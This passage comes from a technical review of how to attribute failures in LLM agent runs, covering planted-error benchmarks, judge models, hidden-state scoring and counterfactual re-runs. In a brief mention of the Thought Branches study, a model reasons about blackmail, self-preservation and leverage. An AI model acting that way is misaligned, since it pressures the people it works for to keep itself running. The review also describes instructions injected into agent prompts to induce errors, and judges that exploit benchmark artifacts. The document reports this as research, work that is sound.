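The study also points to failures that have no decisive step. If the task was ambiguous or its test was broken, the agent may have done nothing wrong, but a judge required to name a step will still name one. The study's automated judge, AutoTriage, can run code and tests to check for such defects, so it can use evidence from outside the transcript.

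*Failure as a Process* provides much more labelled data from real failures. The researchers collected 3,843 runs by coding agents based on seven frontier models and kept 1,794 of them, with over 63,000 steps. Each run has separate labels for the decisive error, the point where it became irreversible, and the first observable failure. In the address example, these could be steps 2, 4 and 5. With separate labels, researchers can tell whether a judge that missed the decisive errorVpicked the irreversible step or a random one.

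### Planting an error to know its origin

Another way to avoid disputed labels is to cause the failure deliberately. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, built a collection of 12,326 failed runs this way. It covers text, images and video, and draws on 26 benchmarks. The procedure is:

1. Take a run in which the agent succeeded.
2. Replay it exactly up to a chosen step.
3. At that step, add an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes it commit an error.
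4. Let the agent continue from there.
5. If the run fails, label the chosen step as the decisive error.

This gives every run a known point of interference without anyone having to read 12,326 transcripts. Success was still possible just before the planted error, because the replay is exact and the original run succeeded from the same prefix.

Replay alone doesn't prove that the planted error caused the failure. Suppose the original address run succeeded, and the researchers replay its first step and then plant a harmless slip at step 2. If the agent's success probability $V$ is 0.68 at this point and the slip doesn't change it, 32% of the continuations will still fail because of some later mistake. Replay alone would label the slip as decisive in all of these failures. This is the same loophole as with the misspelled name in the private note. Comparing the failure rates with and without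 the planted error would show how often the error matters.

*ReCast* gives scores for three judges on 1,251 of the text runs:

| Judge | All at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.3% | 63.6% |

How the judge reads the run matters far more here than which model is used. When reading the whole run at once, Qwen3.5-27B did worse than random choice, which finds the planted step 25.7% of the time. That rate is high because many of these runs have few steps. Even allowing for this, planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. When reading step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna scores about 51% of the way from random choice to a perfect score on Who&When Pro, compared with 19% and 14% on the two parts of Who&When.

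This may be partly because everything before the planted error comes from a successful run, so the first step that looks wrong is usually that error. In a natural failure, a judge that reads step by step may stop too early, at a mistake the agent later corrected.

### What gives a planted error away

A planted error may also be recognisable without any understanding of the run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this on ALFAgent and smolagents, the two text systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to score each step from its words, without the task or the rest of the run, and picked the step with the highest score.

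In one ALFAgent run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed although it hasn't found one. A reader can tell this is wrong only from an earlier step, which shows that the book isn't there. The classifier wasn't given that step, yet it found the planted error in all 311 ALFAgent runs. In smolagents, it found 95.2% of the planted errors from the reasoning alone. Deleting phrases that recurred across the planted steps, such as "repetitive loop", left accuracy on ALFAgent at 98.4%. The words with the largest weights included "already", "so" and "now".

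ALFAgent contains a second clue to where the error was planted. When the run resumes after the error, the later steps contain no written reasoning, so picking the last step that has any, without reading its content, is correct in 310 of the 311 runs.

A judge doesn't necessarily use the giveaway. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 named the planted step in 58.8%, 57.2% and 56.3% of the ALFAgent runs, far less often than the classifier did. To find out what the judges relied on, Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text about the task. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0, but neither model changed a correct answer to the step where the reasoning now ended. Rewording the planted step made almost no difference. But removing the reasoning lowered all three judges' accuracy by over 40 points, so they depend on what the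 agent wrote about its decisions.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, on the labels to act as judges, and both scored at least 99.7% on unaltered runs. When they added the same plausible text after the error, the smaller model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger one lost 31 to 36. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had lost only 4.5 points. The benchmark alone would not distinguish these judges from ones that use the content of the run to find the error.

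ReCast scored 91.4% on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from the same collection. Those runs covered different tasks but had errors planted by the same method, so part of the score may come from recognising planted text. Its scores of 45.4% and 33.3% on Who&When better indicate how well it locates natural failures.

Xu and Gao also compared planted and natural failures directly, using the AFTraj collection. Here the judge receives the transcript one turn at a time, and the turn identified in its first alarm counts as its answer. The probe in the table is a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B.

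| Failures | Words of the current turn | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| 108 planted | 65.7% | 48.1% | 63.9% | 77.8% |
| 55 natural | 20.0% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 30.9% |

Both trained classifiers do far worse on natural failures than on planted ones, so the overall ranking depends on the mix of the two. The word classifier ties with GPT-4.1 overall only because the collection happens to contain about two planted failures for each natural one. The probe ranks first, but DeepSeek V4 Pro would overtake it if fewer than 63% of the failures were planted. GPT-4.1 does not do far worse on natural failures, which is evidence against the idea that planted errors are easy for an untrained judge because the prefix is clean.

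The type of task may explain part of the gap, because all the coding failures in this test were planted and most of the agent failures were natural. Among the 68 agent tasks alone, the word classifier's advantage on planted failures shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the interval for the smaller gap includes zero. A larger sample of 468 agent failures gives clearer evidence that the wording of a turn helps identify planted errors more than natural ones. On planted errors, a classifier that read the words of each turn scored 64.2%, compared with 44.6% for one that saw only the turn's length, position and format. On natural errors, the classifier that read the words scored lower, at 58.1% compared with 63.1%.

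The scoring rule can also be misleading. On Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents were at fault, blaming every agent in the conversation scores 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents at fault counts as correct, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

### Passing evidence back from later steps

Software can score each step of a transcript from a judge model's hidden states and attention as it reads, without having it write an answer. The judge can be a different model from the one that acted, so this also works for agents whose internal states are not public.

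The consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake. In one Who&When run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page, then tries and fails to recover over the following steps. A method that scores each step separately will tend to pick one of those attempts rather than the wrong click. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues designed SOAP to correct for this by attributing signs of error in later steps to the earlier steps they depend on.

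SOAP first needs a score for each step. The researchers take a set of failed runs without step labels and average the hidden states over each step's tokens. A singular value decomposition of these averages gives a list of directions, ordered by how much of the variation each one accounts for. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so these directions mainly describe ordinary behaviour. The researchers choose a band of $m$ neighbouring directions from the list, $d_1, \dots, d_m$, and measure how strongly a new step, with average hidden state $h_t$, projects onto them:

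$$q_t = \frac{(h_t \cdot d_1)^2 + \dots + (h_t \cdot d_m)^2}{m}, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{q_t + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A step that fits the usual pattern poorly has a small $q_t$ and a high score $S_t$.

The second stage uses attention. Let $w_{i,t}$ be the share of step $t$'s attention to earlier steps that goes to step $i$. In a run of $n$ steps, step $i$ then receives the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much they attend to it:

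$$B_i = \frac{w_{i,i+1}\,S_{i+1} + \dots + w_{i,n}\,S_n}{w_{i,i+1} + \dots + w_{i,n}}, \qquad \text{Total}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i.$$

The setting $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of this evidence a step receives. The table shows the formula's results for the address example, using made-up scores and $\gamma = 1$.

| Step | Own score $S$ | Attention from later steps | Evidence passed back $B$ | Total |
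|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (opens the list) | 1.0 | 1.0 from step 2, 0.2 from 3, 0.1 from 4, 0.1 from 5 | 2.61 | 3.61 |
| 2 (picks the wrong person) | 3.0 | 0.8 from step 3, 0.5 from 4, 0.1 from 5 | 2.04 | 5.04 |
| 3 (reads the record) | 1.0 | 0.4 from step 4, 0.1 from 5 | 3.30 | 4.30 |
| 4 (overwrites the address) | 4.0 | 0.7 from step 5 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 5 (reports success) | 0.5 | None | 0 | 0.50 |

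Step 4 looks worst when each step is judged by its own score alone. Step 2 overtakes it when the evidence is passed back, and would do so for any $\gamma$ above about 0.65. But steps 1 and 3 both receive more evidence than step 2, which ranks first only because its own score was already high. Attention shows which steps the model drew on, and a later mistake can draw on a correct step. As reported earlier, attention between sentences also agrees only weakly with the results of resampling.

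With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP scored 47.6% and 34.5% on the two parts of Who&When. ErrorProbe, the best competing method with the same model, scored 39.7% and 21.8%. SOAP also scored highest on a larger collection, CORRECT-Error, with 61.8%. On one part of a third collection, TraceElephant, ErrorProbe with GPT-4o scored higher than SOAP (28.3% to 23.2%).

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues say SOAP needs no step labels for training, but it uses some to choose the layer, the band of directions, the attention layers and $\gamma$. They set aside a fifth of each collection for this, which is only about twelve runs for the hand-built agents. Someone with a new kind of agent would therefore still need to label a few failures, and settings chosen from so few could easily be poor.

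### Learning what a decisive step looks like

*ReCast* first tests whether hidden states distinguish decisive steps from other steps. It uses the silhouette index, which is 1 when two groups are far apart and about 0 when they overlap. On Who&When, the best ordinary representation reached 0.17 for the hand-built agents and 0.03 for the algorithm-built teams, so decisive and other steps were almost completely mixed. The decisive step also closely resembled the step before it.

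SOAP also uses hidden states, but the two findings are compatible because the silhouette index counts every dimension equally, while SOAP uses a chosen layer and a narrow band of directions. A few directions can contain a small amount of useful information that barely affects the overall distance.

ReCast trains a small network to extract that information. A frozen copy of Qwen3.5-27B processes the run, and ReCast takes hidden states from layers that separate decisive steps well. It also records how far each step is from the average step in successful runs. The network then learns to rank the labelled step above the others. After training, the silhouette index rose to 0.59 and 0.29.

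The network can compare each step with all the others in the run, including later ones. Replacing it with a version that scores each step separately lowered accuracy on Who&When only from 41.6% to 40.5%, which is within the variation between training runs. A step's hidden state already reflects everything before it, so the simpler version lost only the information from later steps. Later steps therefore seem to add little for this method, although they are the evidence SOAP was built to use.

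### Scores from an agent's own training

Post-training may already have produced a score for every step. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. Such training usually rewards success but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the original model's probabilities for the next token $a$ after a prefix $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the future reward to expect after that token. The training looks for probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

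$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution multiplies each original probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

The rescaling defines $V^*(s)$, the value of the prefix under this objective. Taking logarithms gives

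$$Q(s,a) - V^*(s) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Oh and colleagues call this the progress advantage. It is negative for a token that training made less likely. If training lowered the chance of picking the wrong person at step 2 from 0.50 to 0.34, the wrong pick has a progress advantage of $\beta \ln(0.34/0.50)$, or about $-0.39\beta$. Computing it takes one pass through each model and no rollouts, which is useful when an agent's actions can't be undone.

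On Who&When, this score nearly matched the step-level accuracy of a method trained for failure attribution. Tuning may explain part of this result, because Oh and colleagues tried several ways of combining token scores into step scores and kept the best one for each task. The formula is also exact only if training reached its optimum. An error that training did not change, such as skipping the postcode comparison, would score about zero. The two models must also differ by the right amount, since a large difference mostly reflects changes in style.

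### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

A successful run of the same task shows what the agent could have done differently. HPFA, the method by Zhu and colleagues whose root-cause definition appeared earlier, collects pairs of runs for training data by having the agent repeat a task until it has one success and one failure. A language model then breaks both runs into small steps, matches the steps that do the same thing, and records which earlier steps each one depends on. Since one step can depend on several others jointly, the result is a hypergraph, a graph whose links can join more than two points.

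The search starts at the successful answer and moves back along these dependencies to the first step that both runs share. The candidates are the steps that follow it only in the failed run. HPFA repairs each candidate in turn and reruns the steps after it. If no repair works, it moves further back. An agent that solves a task with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average to succeed once. HPFA discards tasks that produce only successes or only failures within a fixed number of attempts, so the data leave out the hardest failures.

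Zhu and colleagues collected 2,415 pairs from two mathematics and two programming datasets. They report that HPFA found working repairs more efficiently than competing methods. They then trained a small judge on the results, which needs only the failed transcript. Letting a model retry with the judge's diagnosis improved its accuracy on both kinds of task.

That improvement doesn't show that the judge identifies the right step. In the second stage of training, the judge receives a reward whenever a new attempt that includes its diagnosis succeeds. In the address example, a new attempt succeeds 70% of the time without a diagnosis, so a useless diagnosis would usually be rewarded too. A diagnosis can also help a new attempt succeed by describing the mistake correctly while identifying the wrong step, but choosing a restore point requires the right step.

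*TRACE* does not need a successful run. It works backward through the failed run and applies the rule described earlier at each step, which suits failures where a wrong value passes from step to step.

### What a judge has to guess

A transcript is good evidence of what the agent did and saw. A judge with the full record of the address run can find two people with the same name, a postcode that doesn't match, and an overwritten entry. But the decisive step may depend on what the agent would have done after a different choice, which the transcript doesn't show.

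A second agent might compare postcodes 95% of the time instead of 4%, but forget to in this run. If $V$ is again 0.90 when the agent compares them and 0.22 when it doesn't, $V$ is still about 0.87 after the wrong pick, so step 2 lowers it by only 0.02. Forgetting the comparison at step 3 then lowers it by 0.65. For the first agent, nearly all of the loss before the overwrite came at step 2. The two transcripts could be identical, so no judge could tell from them which step had the larger effect, and it would have to guess from information about similar agents.

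For rollback, the direction of a wrong guess also matters. In the address example, going back one step too far takes about a fifth more work per success than the best restore point, while going back one step too few takes twice as much. Step-level accuracy counts both guesses as equally wrong. According to Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, methods that score steps separately tend to pick too late a step, which in this example is the error that adds more work.

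A judge can also supply a shortlist of likely steps. On the TraceElephant runs with algorithm-built teams, ReCast's first choice was the labelled step 35.7% of the time, and its top five included that step 78.0% of the time. Some of this improvement is due to chance, since one random choice is right 12.6% of the time on these runs and five different random choices could include the labelled step up to 63% of the time. Re-running the agent from each of ReCast's five steps would give direct evidence about which one mattered, but this requires restoring the environment in which the agent was working.

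## Agent failures re-run with one step changed

To re-run a failed agent, a researcher restores the agent and its environment to their state before the suspect step, changes that step, lets the agent continue, and counts how often it now completes the task. The result depends heavily on what replaces the step and on which other runs serve as the comparison.

### Redrawing one step

Causal Agent Replay, the tool by Shah introduced earlier, makes the smallest possible change by having the same model sample step $k$ again before the agent continues. The effect of step $k$ is the share of new runs that avoid the failure. The prompt, tools and model stay the same, so the effect depends only on the random choices from step $k$ onwards. The tool can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier messages or switch to another model.

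Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Suppose a run has three steps and only the second affects the outcome. Step 2 goes wrong 30% of the time, and it went wrong in this run. If we redraw step 2, 70% of the new runs succeed. The same is true if we redraw step 1, because that also redraws step 2. Redrawing step 3 doesn't change the outcome.

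Shah's solution is to pick the latest step with a detectable effect, but as explained earlier, that choice can change with the number of rollouts. Subtracting the effects of neighbouring steps would also work. The runs that redraw step 2 keep step 1 as recorded, so they can be compared with the runs that redraw step 1. The success rate is 70% in both cases, so step 1's own effect is zero. For step 2, the success rate is 70% if the agent redraws it and 0% if the agent keeps it, so its own effect is 70 percentage points. These differences are the drops in success probability $V$, and the tool already makes the runs needed to calculate them.

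### Failures that need two bad steps

Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. For example, an agent might pick the wrong record and also skip the check that would have caught the mistake. Shah tested the tool on an artificial case of this kind with a known answer. Both steps had gone wrong in the original run. The published total implies that, when redrawn, each step goes wrong 30% of the time, independently of the other.

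| Steps kept as recorded | Steps redrawn | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both | 0.09 |
| First | Second | 0.30 |
| Second | First | 0.30 |
| Both | Neither | 1.00 |

Keeping both bad steps instead of redrawing both raises the chance of failure by 0.91. This total is hard to divide between the steps because the effect of each depends on the other. Keeping the first step adds 0.70 if the second is also kept, but only 0.21 if the agent redraws the second. The same figures apply to keeping the second step. Neither figure can be used as the share for both steps, because the shares would add up to 1.40 or 0.42 instead of 0.91.

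The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. For the first step,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1.00 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455.$$

The second step gets the same share as the first, and the two add up to 0.91. Shah's tool used sampled runs to estimate shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and almost nothing for a third step that had no influence. Its estimates summed to 0.909.

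The drops in $V$ also add up to 0.91 but divide it differently. $V$ is 0.91 at the start, 0.70 after the first bad step and 0 after the second, so the drops are 0.21 and 0.70. The second step gets more because the first has already gone wrong. Shapley values ignore the order of the steps, which is reasonable when sharing out responsibility. The order matters for rollback, because a new attempt succeeds 91% of the time from before the first step and 70% of the time from before the second. The Shapley values don't include these success rates.

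Shapley values are more useful when either bad step alone would cause the failure. Correcting only one step then changes nothing, so testing one correction at a time would show no effect for either step. With the same 30% error rates, the total effect is 0.49 and each step's Shapley value is 0.245.

The calculation takes more compute as runs get longer. A run of 20 steps has over a million possible sets of kept steps, so the tool samples random orders instead of trying every set. The tool also has to keep a later action after redrawing an earlier one, which may make no sense for a real agent. In the address example, if the tool keeps step 4 while redrawing step 2, the agent could pick the right person and then overwrite the other person's address.

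Shah tested the tool only on two synthetic models, one with a single decisive step and one with the pair above. These tests show that the estimates are correct when the steps are simple random variables, but not how well the method works on a real agent, whose later actions depend on the text of its earlier ones.

### What replaces the suspect step

Other methods replace the suspect step with an action known or believed to be correct, or add a message that explains the mistake. The choice of method can change which step looks responsible. The table gives the success probability in the address example after three treatments of a step.

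| What the agent continues from | Step 2 (picks a person) | Step 3 (reads the record) |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded action | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| A fresh sample from the same model | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| The correct action | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Replacing the recorded action with a fresh sample gains 0.43 at step 2 but only 0.03 at step 3. Replacing it with the correct action gains 0.65 at step 2 and 0.68 at step 3. Resampling therefore points to step 2, even though correcting step 3 helps slightly more, because a fresh sample hardly ever includes the postcode comparison.

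Re-running the agent with a fresh sample at one step shows what an ordinary rollback would achieve. If the step is instead replaced with a correct action, the re-run shows what the agent could achieve with help, and can reveal a habitual mistake that resampling would miss. But the correction may also give the agent knowledge it didn't have, and the new run may succeed because of that knowledge even if the original mistake was elsewhere.

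### Corrected actions

*AgenTracer*, the trained judge described earlier, got some of its training labels from runs with corrected actions. Shah describes the method as replacing an action with a known correct one. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *Who&When Pro* objects that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the steps before the replaced action may also change. If they do, the new outcome could result from one of those earlier steps instead of the correction. No published figure shows how often this happens.

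*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tried corrections at every step except the last. For each step, a language model proposed three small edits, and the step counted as responsible if at least one edit turned the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%.

The researchers gave the model that wrote the corrections the right answer to the task, but told it not to use the answer directly. To measure the effect of this hint, they compared the success rates of individual proposals with and without it on a subset of the failures.

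| Benchmark | Failures repaired | Proposals that worked, answer shown | Proposals that worked, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.4% | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 41.2% | 54.3% | 60.6% |
| SealQA Hard (questions needing web search) | 21.9% | 62.6% | 41.4% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web search) | 44.5% | 64.7% | 58.7% |

Access to the answer made a large difference on SealQA Hard, although that comparison covers only 21 failures. On a search task, a proposal can put the missing fact into the agent's reasoning, so the run succeeds without the agent having found it. Hiding the answer did not hurt results on the mathematics and programming tasks, so a leaked answer can't explain those repairs.

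Many of the re-runs were also predictions. The software executed the corrected program on MBPP, but on the other three benchmarks a language model judged whether the changed run would have succeeded, so only 201 of the 555 repairs came from execution. Bonagiri and colleagues hand-checked 30 predicted repairs from each of the two search benchmarks. Of the repairs they could judge, 90.9% were correct on SealQA Hard and 86.2% on MedBrowseComp.

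A run also has many chances to succeed by luck, because three proposals for each of ten candidate steps give it 30 attempts. If a useless edit were followed by success 5% of the time, at least one of the 30 would succeed in 79% of runs. Re-running the same number of times with each recorded step unchanged would show how many repairs were real, but CausalFlow doesn't include this control.

### Comparing a correction with the original action

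Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, added this control. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where small models acted as agents that issued refunds, sent emails and corrected stock records. Another model, the diagnoser, read a complete failed run, chose one step and supplied one replacement action. The test then had four parts:

1. The software rebuilt the state before the chosen step by repeating the recorded actions, and checked that every tool result was identical.
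2. It executed the replacement, and the original agent continued alone, five times.
3. It executed the original action instead, and the agent again continued five times.
4. The score was the first success rate minus the second.

The best of the 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, repaired 55.8% of continuations. The agent recovered unaided in about 4.5% of continuations from the steps Grok 4.7 chose, and subtracting these leaves a score of 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. No difference between models was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

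The subtraction lowered some models' scores more than others'. Claude Fable 5.1 had a slightly higher raw success rate than Claude Opus 5.5 (47.7% compared with 45.5%). After subtraction, Fable scored 36.1 points and Opus 42.9, because Fable more often chose steps from which the agent could recover by itself. When Canale and Soulis repeated the original action at random steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They say the control removes this amount from every score, but the published figures imply reductions of only 2 to 12 points, because the diagnosers mostly chose steps from which recovery was rare.

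The 62 failures in the test are not typical of all failures, because Canale and Soulis removed most runs that failed through bad luck. They kept a task only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts, and then dropped any run if more than one of five continuations from its first irreversible action succeeded. The results therefore apply mainly to habitual mistakes, which sampling again would seldom fix.

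One failure shows why a successful correction doesn't identify the origin. An agent had to refund a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it. The automatic check flagged only the email. Nine diagnosers replaced the email at step 43, and four or five of the five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

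A diagnoser that writes the email has done part of the agent's task. The same is true in many of the cases where the diagnoser chose the final step, which was usually missing one action. Corrections in those final-step cases worked 90% of the time. Canale and Soulis limited how much a diagnoser could communicate by discarding or shortening free text, but it could still supply a correct refund amount, which is the result of work the agent had failed to do.

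They say their score measures effective repair, not root cause. In their example, an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the refund can lead to success, and either counts as a repair under the score. Step 5 is the better restore point if later refunds depend on the same policy, but if only one refund was wrong, restarting from step 40 avoids re-running 35 steps.

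Repeating the original action controls for luck, but it doesn't test whether the chosen step was the right one. A capable model might find a helpful action at almost any step. The study's closest test of this forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step of every run. It scored 28.1 points, compared with 45.2 when it could choose the step. The choice of step therefore mattered, but more than half of the benefit remained without it.

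*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) made the missing comparison for code repair. Rewriting the passage that tests marked as suspect succeeded in 4.3% of cases, compared with 1.1% for a random passage of the same size. The difference of 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 6.2) fell short of the study's preset target of five points. Writing a new program without looking at the old one worked better than rewriting the suspect passage. Knowing the suspect location helped somewhat, but not enough to make a local repair worthwhile.

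### Edited plans and repair messages

In a team of agents, one agent often plans the work and instructs the others. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests suspected errors by editing those plans and instructions. It divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. A language model proposes where each attempt went wrong and writes an edit. The method then restores a saved state from just before that point, inserts the edit and runs the agents three times.

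An edit counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents mostly followed it but made little or no progress. If they didn't follow it, the result is usually inconclusive. In the remaining cases, the agents made progress but did not finish, and the edit counts as partly validated.

| Failed runs from | Edited attempts | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
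|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench tasks | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA tasks | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (school mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The main experiments included no unedited re-runs from the same point, so the success rates don't show how much the edits helped. If an unedited run would succeed 25% of the time, at least two of three would succeed 15.6% of the time, and a useless edit would count as validated that often. This is close to the rate for the Who&When tasks. The true unedited success rate could be much lower. Canale and Soulis cite another collection of failures in which unguided re-runs repaired only 6.9%, but the rate has to be measured for each set of tasks.

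Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that criticise and revise the finished answer. Neither of those methods repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When, but DoVer had far more chances. It edited an average of four attempts per run and tried each edit three times, which made about twelve new runs for each failure.

In one refuted case, DoVer attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a data file, and told the agent to open the file. The agent did so and the task failed again. It had already opened the same file in the original run, so the proposed explanation was wrong. Other refutations may be misleading, because a correct diagnosis can lead to a poor edit, and a second mistake can still cause the failure after the first is fixed.

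The inconclusive cases exposed gaps in the browsing agent's tools. The agent had no command for jumping to the bottom of a page and couldn't read PDF files properly. After the researchers fixed both problems, DoVer's edits could repair three previously inconclusive runs. No choice of restore point would have been enough without those fixes.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors in runs that end normally but give a wrong answer. It picks a step that may have caused the error, inserts a message written to correct the diagnosed problem, and runs the agent again. If the answer becomes correct, the method uses that change as evidence to revise its choice of step. Across four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same judging model, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls.

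A repair message can act as a hint. If someone tells the address agent that it has the wrong person, the message may rescue the run whether it arrives before step 3 or before step 4. A successful re-run therefore shows that the message contained useful information, but is weak evidence of where the mistake began. REFLECT has controls for this, including uninformative messages and messages placed at the wrong step. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the repairs ran at a temperature of 0 and these controls at 0.2, so temperature could account for part of any difference between them.

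Correcting a false claim late in a run is sometimes a better test than correcting it where it first appeared. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) studies coding agents whose reasoning contains false claims about the program. The researchers replay each run to just before the agent submits its work, send a message correcting one claim, and ask for a revised program. Restarting from the claim itself could produce a completely different program, which would be hard to compare with the original. The late correction tests whether a false claim is linked to a particular defect, but not whether the agent would have avoided the defect if it had never made the claim.

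### Text that the model would not have written

A replacement can have too little effect as well as too much. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) found that replacement sentences sampled from the model itself changed its later reasoning more than sentences written by a person or another model. The researchers suggest that the model corrects or ignores text from elsewhere because it is unlike what the model normally writes.

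Models also correct errors less often in their own output than in a user's message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments that kept the wording of a wrong claim the same and changed only its labeled source. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a stored memory instead of their own reasoning.

These results make a failed correction harder to interpret. If a handwritten plan has no effect, it may have been inserted at the wrong step, or the agent may have ignored it. DoVer's inconclusive cases include failures to follow an instruction, although missing tools explain some of them. Outside text introduces two opposite biases, since it can help by supplying information and can fail because the agent doesn't treat it as its own.

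Macar and colleagues avoid inserting text the model didn't write by sampling many sentences from the model at the chosen point and keeping those with the desired meaning. This is practical if the model writes such sentences fairly often. If the model never takes the right action, a researcher has to write that action to test it.

A removed idea may also return later in the text. Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's resilience by counting how many times they have to remove its content before it stays out of the rest of the trace. In a scenario where a model considers blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience and the smallest effect on the outcome. Sentences that contained plans or identified leverage scored higher on both. If a rollback deletes a highly resilient idea only once, the idea is likely to return.

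In one study, researchers gave a model a prompt that hinted at an answer, then copied progressively longer parts of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer rose gradually with the length of the copied text, and no single sentence decided it. In a case like this, replacing one sentence would remove only a small part of the hint's influence, so a search for one faulty step would find little.

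### Keeping the random draws fixed

All the re-runs above let the agent make new random choices after the changed step, so they estimate how often runs of this kind would succeed. Someone investigating a particular failure may instead want to know whether that run would have succeeded with one step changed and the same randomness. The common random numbers mentioned earlier are meant for this question. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use them with text.

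Their method draws a token in a way that separates the model's preferences from chance. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number $U_v$ from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then writes the token with the highest sum:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v \big[\ln P(v \mid \text{prefix}) + U_v\big].$$

This picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. To find what would have happened after an edit, the software changes the text, recalculates the probabilities and reuses the same values of $U_v$. It can reproduce these values by saving the state of the random number generator at each step, so it doesn't need to store a number for every token in the vocabulary.

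Suppose the model gave token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the draw selected A. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same random numbers must select A again, because A has become more likely relative to B. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. Sampling with new random numbers would select B 30% of the time.

The address example also shows the difference. Suppose a clearer customer list at step 1 would have cut the chance of a wrong pick at step 2 from 0.34 to 0.17, and that a single token determines the pick. A fresh sample from the clearer list is wrong 17% of the time. Among runs that originally picked the wrong person, reusing the random numbers repeats the mistake in $0.17/0.34$, or half, of them. This rate is higher because the random draws in the failed runs favoured the wrong person, and the re-runs use the same draws.

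The method would also rule out the irrelevant first step in the earlier three-step run. Changing that step leaves the probabilities at step 2 unchanged, so the same random numbers produce the same mistake and the run still fails.

Matching draws is still a problem once the texts diverge. The method reuses random numbers by position, so an edit that adds one word can shift every later choice to a different set of numbers. Common settings that exclude unlikely tokens from the draw can also break counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on stories and on tests for demographic bias, with edits as small as a changed name, but not on failed agents.

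More data can't fully determine what would have happened in a single run after an edit. Sampling procedures that give every token the same probabilities can still produce different outcomes after the edit, so the answer depends partly on which procedure is used. Success rates from ordinary resampling don't depend on this choice, and a real rollback normally draws new random numbers anyway, so these rates are a better basis for rollback.

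### Restoring the same state

An agent's environment has its own random events, such as occasional tool failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a saved state held enough information to reproduce these events. They used 24 states from a simulated agent task in which tool calls failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. A fixed script replaced the language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

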